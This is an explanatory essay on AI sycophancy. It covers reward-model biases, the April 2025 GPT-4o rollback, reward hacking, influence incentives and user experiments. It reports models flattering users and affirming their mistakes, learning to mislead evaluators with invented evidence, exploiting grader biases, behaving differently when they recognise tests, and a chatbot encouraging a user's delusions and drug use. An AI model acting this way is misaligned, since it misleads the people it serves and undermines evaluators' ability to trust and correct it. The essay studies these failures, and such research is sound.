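Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave flattering feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. In a best-of-N test, however, an earlier model repeated users' mistakes and gave in to their suggested answers less often. Sycophancy fell further when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the dialogue that the reward model was scoring. These best-of-N results resemble the example with a bonus of 0.1, in which flattery declines but remains more common than it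 would be without the bias. Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

Matching a user's beliefs is a fault only if the beliefs don't deserve agreement, and the 2023 analysis did not sort users' claims by whether they did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, sorted them this way in three datasets: HH-RLHF, one from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts), and Community Alignment, which has ratings from annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the grader agreed with the majority of human labellers 92% of the time.

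The grader found that raters only modestly favoured validating answers:

| | Preferred answer was more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Raters often had good reason to favour the more validating answer. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 4 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but fell to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and to −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly favoured the less validating answer.

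Ties are the most common outcome in these results, and Community Alignment has almost no overall preference for a model to learn. These findings weaken the simple explanation that people like agreement, rate flattery highly and so teach it to models. If that were the main cause, one would expect a strong preference for validating answers in every dataset, including where users are wrong.

But a small preference can still matter. In the business plan example, a 55% preference was enough to raise flattery from 30% to 76%. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time. The 55% and 59% figures aren't strictly comparable, because a validating answer in these datasets may also be better in other ways. On Chatbot Arena, the preference sometimes persists even when the user is wrong, which is the case that matters.

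That exception matters because people on Chatbot Arena rate replies to their own prompts, as users do when they press a thumbs-up button. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the bias will be stronger when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that repeat it. The difference between the datasets fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions to raters and the models they compare.

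A reward model could also learn to overvalue agreement from sensible ratings. If most claims in a dataset are valid, the better answer will usually be the one that agrees, and the reward model may learn to score agreement highly whether or not a claim is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the ratings to test it.

*One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), provides some evidence for this from tests of five finished reward models. The researchers selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers tried to remove this bias by deleting a direction in each model's internal activations that tracked agreement. They could not reduce agreement with wrong users without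 also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. This would be expected if the models had learned from data in which agreement and correctness usually occurred together.

### Agreement and AI judges

When an AI model rates answers, the agreement bonus can come from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values that AI models express in real conversations, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write a grading rubric for each value. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

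For each of 20 values, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that followed the rubric and the other with a judge that stressed the opposite value. They then counted *inappropriate agreement*, meaning answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. After 1,000 training steps, the rate averaged 39.88% for the copies with supportive rubrics and 36.93% for their counterparts, a difference of 2.95 points. The copy with the supportive rubric had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

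A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so stressing one of these values added only about 2 points to an already high rate. However, the gap between the paired rubrics grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, and kept growing until training ended. That fits the reweighting formula, in which a constant bonus has more effect as optimisation gets stronger.

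The researchers had screened 3,602 values for ones likely to produce this result. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can create an agreement bonus, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

A judge told to avoid sycophancy may still reward it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma model compare answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices, and it still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the reward model had a visible weight for each criterion, they could replace this bonus with a penalty. As they increased the penalty, ratings of identical content depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

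*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from making sycophancy more common. In the business plan example, a penalty of 0.2 points would give the flattering and candid answers equal scores and leave flattery at 30%. Cancelling the entire bias would take a penalty of 0.4 points and reduce flattery to 5%. Either penalty requires a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses the user's view only through what it emphasises.

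### Praise

The evidence that human raters reward praise is weaker. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions in which a user expressed an opinion, and had a language model make the answers more flattering without changing the rest of the content. In their example, the rewritten answer to a question about exercise tells the user that they are "absolutely right to ask" and calls the question insightful. Most human raters preferred the flattering version for only about half of the questions, so on average the flattery neither helped nor hurt.

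Four reward models also favoured the flattering versions at roughly the human rate, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when used as judges instead, chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats its results as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or AI oversight, which might avoid people's biases. But the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested in 2025 had a much stronger bias toward flattering language of this kind than human raters did. The rewrites combined praise with agreement, so it isn't clear which the judges were responding to.

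Newer assistants give unwarranted praise far more often on some subjects than on others. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of its responses about moral reasoning, but in 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry. The rate on moral reasoning was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The praise was mostly for what users had written or concluded, and less often for their intelligence or effort.

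Training could produce this pattern if evaluators penalised misplaced praise only when they could check the answer. But the study measured what assistants wrote, not what their evaluators had rewarded, and a chemistry question may give an assistant less to praise.

### Confident tone and convincing mistakes

The effect of a confident tone on scores is easier to isolate because an answer can sound confident regardless of what the user believes. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and left others as direct statements. All five reward models favoured wrong answers without the hedge over the same answers with it. When only the correct answer included the hedge, the models' accuracy at identifying it fell by an average of 22.6%.

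In this case the researchers could reduce the bias by deleting one direction in the model's activations, with little effect on its accuracy elsewhere. The same kind of correction failed for agreement, so fixing overconfidence may leave agreement in place.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and another model to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, but correctness barely improved.

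The evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. In one story set-up, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models trained on stories had become better at inventing plausible evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong choice. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

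Later work has cast serious doubt on these figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and re-ran one of the story set-ups. They found that the reward model had scored answers about each story without access to the story. The model in training was given only a short extract, which in about 86–88% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

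The critics then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but correctness still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

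Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Their work is still reason enough not to treat a 24-point rise in accepted mistakes as typical of RLHF. The original experiment is better evidence of what happens when an evaluator can't check the answers. In the score formula, differences in quality then have little effect on the score, so optimisation raises it mostly by exploiting the evaluator's biases.

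The critics accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They say that training on feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, has already caused this problem.

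## Which mechanism today's assistants show

A fixed bias in the evaluator is enough to produce flattery, but something like Russell's process could also be happening. People who use assistants pick up facts, revise their opinions and get used to a certain kind of answer, and some of those changes could raise an assistant's later scores. Whether training favours such changes depends on distinctions that are easy to miss.

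### Influence as an effect and as an incentive

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person would have developed without the system. Because a person could develop in many ways, they compare the probability of each path the person's cognitive state could take with and without the system. A system has an influence effect if these probabilities differ, and an influence incentive if every best-scoring policy changes them. If at least one best-scoring policy leaves them unchanged, there is no incentive by this definition, although the system might still learn a best-scoring policy that changes them.

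Keeping a person's views from changing can therefore count as influence. In an example from the same paper, a man called Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. Its designers learn a reward model from his preferences at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and then train the chatbot to score well on that model over many simulated exchanges. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. A before-and-after survey would show no change in Charlie, although the chatbot had altered the course of his life. This matters for sycophancy, which largely consists of confirming what people already think.

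The baseline is hard to define for a chat assistant. If the assistant does nothing, the user might ask a friend, search the web or drop the matter, and each of these gives a different baseline. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the "do nothing" option is an assumption, and argue that designers should be more cautious where it is hard to define. An experiment can compare one assistant with another, or with having no assistant, but its result holds only relative to that alternative.

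Even a careful comparison showing that an assistant changed its users doesn't show that training rewarded the change. Suppose a trial found that a month with a flattering assistant made people more confident in their business ideas. The assistant may have learned to flatter because raters liked flattering answers, and users' confidence may have played no part in its training. To show that training favoured the change in confidence, researchers would have to show that the change raised the reward.

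### Wants, beliefs and standards

An assistant's answers can change a user in several ways. When the driver with the rattling engine hears that his car is certainly fine, he believes it and feels relieved. If he gets many answers like this, he may start to expect definite answers and rate an assistant lower when it admits it can't tell. He may also come to want the assistant's reassurance more than a mechanic's inspection.

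Only the last of these is a change in what he wants, which is what Russell's passage is about. Carroll and colleagues' term "cognitive state" covers all of them. A lowered standard is particularly hard to distinguish from a change in preferences, because it would affect ratings in exactly the same way. A driver who no longer expects caveats will rate the same overconfident answer more highly, although he still wants a safe car and a small bill.

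It seems best to use the term "preference modification" only for changes in what people want. If it also covered changes in what they believe, an encyclopaedia would count as modifying preferences whenever it corrected a reader's belief. But a system could benefit from lowering people's standards in much the same way as from changing their wants, so anyone looking for one of these effects should look for the other too.

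### The person who rates and the person who uses

Under basic RLHF, a model's direct incentive is to influence the person giving the feedback, as Carroll and colleagues point out in a footnote about annotators who judge conversations they took no part in. They add that this incentive may correspond to particular ways of influencing the person in the conversation. A tone that reassures an annotator reading the transcript will often reassure the user too, even though training doesn't reward reassuring the user.

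AI judges make the separation clearer. A model acting as judge normally starts each comparison afresh, so an assistant's answers can't change its later preferences unless the company retrains it, but the assistant can still learn what the judge rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, and adds that most of the feedback on the model has been negative. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, the model pursues high ratings at the expense of its users, which is bias exploitation with hardly any influence on what users want.

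### Three hard cases

A salesman tells a customer that she has an excellent eye, and she buys the coat. The compliment lifts her mood and briefly makes her want the coat more. The salesman has an incentive to cause this change because the sale depends on it, but he relies on a liking for compliments that she already had. If her taste in coats and her liking for praise are the same the next day, he has exploited a bias.

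Now suppose he compliments her every Saturday, until she visits mainly for the compliments and buys something each time to earn one. He has given her a new want, which brings him more sales on later Saturdays. He may use the same words on every visit, so a transcript of a single sale can't show which of the two he is doing.

Even a large change in someone's wants is weak evidence that anything rewarded the change. For example, a teacher reads poetry with a pupil who finds it tedious, and by the summer the pupil reads it for pleasure. The change is deep and lasting, but a teacher on a fixed salary earns nothing extra from it, so her pay gives her no incentive to produce it. If the school paid her according to pupils' year-end ratings, she would gain from pupils who had come to enjoy poetry, and perhaps just as much from pupils who had come to enjoy easy lessons.

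The hardest case is an answer that persuades its rater before she scores it. A crowd-worker thinks a claim is probably false, reads an answer that argues for it skilfully, ends up half convinced and gives the answer a high score. The answer has changed her beliefs and been rewarded for it within a few minutes.

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the incentive to influence him depends on when he judges the content. Bob's original self rates the first showing −100, so a system that collects his reactions as it goes needs three steps to gain from influencing him. If he rates that showing only afterwards, once he has become a believer, it scores +100 and the system gains at the first step. Carroll and colleagues therefore call judgement after the fact "carte blanche for influence incentives". A short horizon does not rule out an influence incentive, because a single episode can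 reward changing someone's state.

A persuaded rater hasn't necessarily been misled, though, because good explanations persuade people too. The crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' study preferred corrections that explained the user's mistake to ones that didn't. A company wants its raters to learn from a good answer and score it highly, but a rater misled by a bad answer gives it the same high score.

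Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that quality control based on agreement between raters can't remove a bias the raters share. They are discussing bias from stressful working conditions, but an answer that misled most raters in the same way would also pass such a check.

Persuading a rater still differs from the process Russell describes. It mainly changes her belief about one claim, and the assistant's reward is unaffected if she soon forgets the subject. In Russell's process, the change in the person has to last until a later reward arrives.

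### Why RLHF is both retrospective and short-sighted

Carroll and colleagues list RLHF for language models under two of the eight objectives they compare. One is *final reward*, in which the person as they are at the end judges everything that came before. The other is *myopic reward*, in which only the current step counts. Both descriptions can fit because they divide the same process into steps of different sizes.

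A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If each token counts as an action, a 300-token answer is an episode of 300 steps. During those steps the rater reads, forms an opinion and perhaps changes her mind before judging the whole answer. Every token can therefore help to create the state of mind in which she judges it, and the paper lists flattery, authoritativeness and hiding information as possible ways of doing so.

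If the whole answer counts as one action, the episode has a single step, and the system is short-sighted.

The researchers admit that the token-by-token description stretches the idea of preference change. It also assumes that each rater returns to the same starting state before reading the next answer. If that assumption fails, the reward model learns from a mixture of people in different states of mind, which is harder to analyse but could still favour influence. The one-step description is also somewhat loose, because it can model the rater as judging from her state either before or after the answer. If she judges from her state afterwards, the two descriptions of RLHF are equivalent.

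Basic RLHF can therefore reward an assistant for changing a rater's mind during an answer, but not for how a user changes afterwards. Carroll and colleagues also explain sycophancy this way, saying that the model in effect infers something about the user's state and tailors its response to win approval, even though it optimises only a single step.

### Three tests for preference modification

Positive answers to these questions would be evidence that an assistant had gone beyond exploiting biases:

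1. Does the model give up approval now in return for approval later?
2. Does the behaviour disappear when no later reward can follow?
3. Does the model steer people towards wants that are easier to satisfy?

The strongest sign that an assistant was changing its users would be that it gave up some approval now to get more later, because a system that only exploits users' existing biases always gives the answer that scores best now. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained gave up clicks in this way when it showed left-wing users right-wing articles that few of them clicked on. An assistant might do something similar by discouraging users from trusting their own judgement, even if this earned it some thumbs-down ratings, if those users later relied on it more and rated it more generously.

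Known sycophancy looks very different because it gains approval immediately. GPT-4 abandoned its correct answer about rice production as soon as the user doubted it, and unearned praise also pleases the user at once. This doesn't fully rule out the mechanism Russell warned about, because an answer can please someone today and also make them want more of the same tomorrow, as flattery may well do. Nobody appears to have systematically searched a commercial assistant's conversations for cases where an answer lowered immediate approval but increased it later. That search would need the scores the company's own training gives each turn.

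Researchers can best test the role of later reward by training two copies of an assistant in the same way, except that for one copy nothing after the current answer counts toward the reward. Telling a trained assistant that this is the user's last message would prove little, because a habit learned in training can persist where it no longer earns reward.

Existing research has in effect already run the half of this experiment that leaves out later reward. Reward models usually score one answer at a time, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found that those scores alone were enough to predict whether optimisation would make an assistant more or less sycophantic.

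Some sycophancy may arise without a reward. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez and colleagues found it in pretrained models in 2023, but the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist could not replicate this on OpenAI's base models. A pretrained model might learn to agree by imitation, since people often agree with each other in its training text. The same paper describes recent work on seven small models in which one sentence stating the user's opinion reliably induced sycophancy, without any history between the user and the assistant, while claims of expertise made almost no difference.

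Assistants can therefore become sycophantic without being trained on later reward. Later reward could still make them more sycophantic, but no company appears to have published results for a commercial assistant trained in the same way except that later reward counts.

The remaining test is which way a model pushes people. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her health worries works better than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice would end up content, with wants that are easy to meet. If real assistants behaved like this, people who started with different wants should drift towards the same undemanding ones, much as the simulated users in the 2022 recommender study ended up in one region of the circle.

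Sycophancy usually pushes people in different directions, depending on the views they already hold. The ELEPHANT benchmark, which *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises, tested 11 models on moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. If two friends fall out over a broken promise, a model that behaves this way tells each friend that he or she is right. We would expect this from a system that goes along with the opinions people already have.

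However, both friends might come away with a stronger wish to hear that they are right. An assistant could strengthen that wish without changing anyone's opinions, and someone who wants agreement above all else is very easy to satisfy. The benchmark can't detect this because it examines answers, not their readers. A proper test would survey people away from the assistant, before and after months of use, about what they want from it. It would also check whether training had favoured the versions of the assistant that changed what people said they wanted. Nobody seems to have done this either.

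The known behaviour of models in single exchanges thus fits bias exploitation. The strongest reason to suspect something beyond that is that OpenAI considered what users did after a conversation ended when it chose a version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it since its launch in May 2024, each focused on personality and helpfulness. For the April update, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, improved memory and fresher data. One of the changes was the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

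OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.14 points. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, so optimisation now favours flattery even though neither signal has become more biased.

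The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose the update. It reports that engineers created many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users. The version that did best was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

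Before the launch, HH also went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told the reporters that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, the testers had doubts. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and it relied on those results despite a few experts' unease.

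The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, engineers tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

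That previous version, called GG, dated from late March and was flattering too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The thumbs-up signal was added in April, so it can't explain the flattery in a version from March, but it probably made that flattery worse.

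### Momentary approval or return visits

As far as the model's training goes, the episode looks like bias exploitation on a very large scale. The thumbs-up signal captured users' immediate reactions, and the teams that analyzed HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. People already liked flattery before HH, so this explanation doesn't require the update to have changed what anyone wanted.

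But people at OpenAI, not the training algorithm, chose HH over the other candidates, and their evidence included return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Whether someone returns tomorrow depends partly on how today's conversation affected them. A company that chooses versions by this measure is therefore selecting over a horizon of at least a day, even if no model optimizes for anything beyond its current answer. If one candidate had made people crave validation and come back for more, those visits would have counted in its favour in the A/B test.

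Choosing among, say, five versions puts little pressure on any single trait, because the company can only pick from what training has already produced and the versions differ in many ways at once. Training, by contrast, adjusts the model repeatedly after scoring individual answers. The company's choices could still add up over many updates, as a breeder's do, provided each new version inherits whatever made the last one popular and managers keep using the same measure.

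GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating than its predecessor, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This general usage target is weaker evidence than a decision about a particular model would be, but it shows that the commercial pressure continued after the rollback.

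HH's higher return rate could have causes other than preference modification. HH may simply have been more useful. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Or HH may have satisfied a liking for praise that users already had. The extra visits would be evidence of preference modification only if HH had given people a new or stronger want, and an A/B test measures the combined effect of all three.

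After the A/B test, OpenAI could have told the two mechanisms apart by giving the same plain-spoken version to people who had used HH and people who hadn't. If HH had created an appetite for validation, its former users would have rated the plain-spoken version lower than the others did. The rollback put a vast number of people through a similar sequence, but there was no comparison group, and the version they went back to also flattered them. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters give the size of HH's lead or the length of the test, and a short test might end before anyone's wants could change.

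Bias exploitation is therefore enough to explain the model's behaviour in April 2025. OpenAI's way of choosing between models contained an incentive that could favour preference modification, though there is no evidence that it had done so by then. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* promised a remedy, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which could bring a longer horizon into training as well.

### Results from late 2026

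After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. According to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a set of third-party notes on an Anthropic post, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions.

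Progress since then is harder to judge. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of three other recent Claude models on a variety of measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results broadly comparable to those of Opus 5 on usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity, with slightly more even-handed answers to political prompts. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had reported mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on the same group of evaluations. Each of these categories combines many behaviours, so flattery could have become rarer or more common without changing the overall assessment.

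OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health, hallucinations and alignment, which include tests of deception towards users and of mental health conversations with simulated users. No heading in those sections mentions sycophancy.

All such results measure how often an assistant misbehaves but don't show what in its training led it to do so. They may also misstate the frequency, because newer models often recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) points to a figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43%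 of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A model that recognises an audit might flatter less than it does with ordinary users, which would make its score look better than it should. The same problem could affect an experiment on preference modification. A long series of conversations with simulated users may look like a test to the model, and a strategy that pays only with real people might then never appear.

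## How people change after talking to a flattering assistant

An assistant's flattery can change people whether or not its training rewarded the change. Someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend and is told they were right may act on that answer. Researchers can detect such effects by running experiments on users, without knowing how the company trained the model.

The results depend on what researchers compare the flattering assistant with and what they measure. After the conversation, a person can judge a quarrel differently, believe something new or want something new, and only the last would be preference modification.

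### Judging a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum.

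In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model affirmed people's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other did not.

Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups were:

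| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people already knew the other person and had lived through the argument. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group.

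Neither a warmer tone nor the label on the reply significantly changed these judgements, although people trusted the same words less when they thought an AI had written them. The effects were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective, and many described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why fewer people apologised.

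These experiments compared an assistant that affirmed people's actions with one that disapproved of them. Neither was neutral, and Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. A one-point gap could therefore mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both.

A later experiment suggests that criticism may account for a good part of it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic group was no more inclined to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so the two results don't contradict each other,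 but the large effects in the table probably overstate what flattery does on its own.

### Decisions made with and without an assistant

For many practical questions, the relevant alternative to a flattering assistant is no assistant, rather than a sterner one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without an assistant, after chatting with an ordinary one, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

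The ordinary assistant was biased towards the user, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted that the chats would push these people further apart.

More sycophancy weakened this convergence, but even the more sycophantic assistant did not drive people significantly further apart than having no assistant.

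Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that biased advice still contains information. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant made people slightly more accurate. People who expect an assistant to take their side can also discount its support. Those who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users.

This may work less well for a quarrel. An assistant can give an investor new information about risk, but for a falling-out between friends it has only the user's account, which usually leaves out the other side's best points. Its reply may contain little besides a judgement.

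### Political opinions

Political beliefs are a harder test for the view that people see through flattery, because many people want their side to be right. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

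In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the standard model, a second with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their opinion on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the chat. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare instead.

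Sycophantic chatbots made opinions more extreme and people more certain of them, while disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. Participants saw the sycophantic versions as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes. The changes came from versions explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

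The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation, which usually come together in a sycophantic answer. Some chatbots gave facts that supported the user's opinion, and others validated the user without giving any facts. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the more extreme opinions, while validation was mainly responsible for people's enjoyment. If this holds more widely, training chatbots on users' enjoyment would reward validation, which does less to change opinions, and any change in opinion would largely be a by-product of the facts that came with it.

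A smaller study found less change. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, or an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, though people who used the objective version were more likely than default users to lose confidence in their opinions. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Its topics were also less partisan than gun control or abortion.

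### How an ideal reasoner can drift into a false belief

Experiments on short chats provide little evidence about people who talk to an assistant for weeks and become convinced of something bizarre. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A group called the Human Line Project has recorded nearly 300 such cases.

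A natural assumption is that these people reasoned badly. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from what she hears. She is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to say it.
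2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts, such as the day's news stories. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial chatbot picks one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever most supports the opinion she has just voiced, and it may invent a fact to do so.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

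If she believes the chatbot is impartial, each report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies the odds she gives to their being dangerous by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at 50%, one such report takes her to 60% and two take her to 69%. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is 99% sure of the falsehood, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

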